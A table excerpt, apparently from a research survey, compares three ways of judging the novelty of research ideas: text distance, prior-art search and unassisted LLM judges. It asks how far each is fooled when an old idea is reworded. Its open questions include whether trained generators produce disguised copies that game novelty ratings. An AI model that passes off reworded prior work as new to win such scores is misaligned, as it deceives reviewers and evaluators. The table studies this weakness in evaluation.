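| Distance from earlier texts | At most the distance between the rewording and its source, if the nearest text sets the score. Hiding a match gains little if the score averages many texts, because even an exact copy hardly lowers it. | In Liu and Zhai's benchmark, adding a paraphrase to the pool lowered the nearest-text score of 99 per cent of papers, but typically left a good part of it. | Whether scores that rise during training reflect new content or only new wording |
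| Prior-art search | A complete change of verdict, if the search misses the source. An empty search cannot confirm novelty. | Several checks recognised more than 90 per cent of disguised proposals in the study by Liu and colleagues, but the source was in a pool of at most 20 papers. | How often a search of millions of papers finds a disguised source, and whether generators trained like that of Kargupta and colleagues produce disguised copies |
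| LLM judge without search | Unknown for an old idea in new terms. Style can change which ideas reach the top of a ranking. | Restyling replaced nearly five of the top 30 ideas in the experiments of Ji and colleagues. A change of format made two of six judges less accurate on single ideas in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*. | How novelty ratings of one old idea vary across many wordings, and what a generator learns from such ratings alone |
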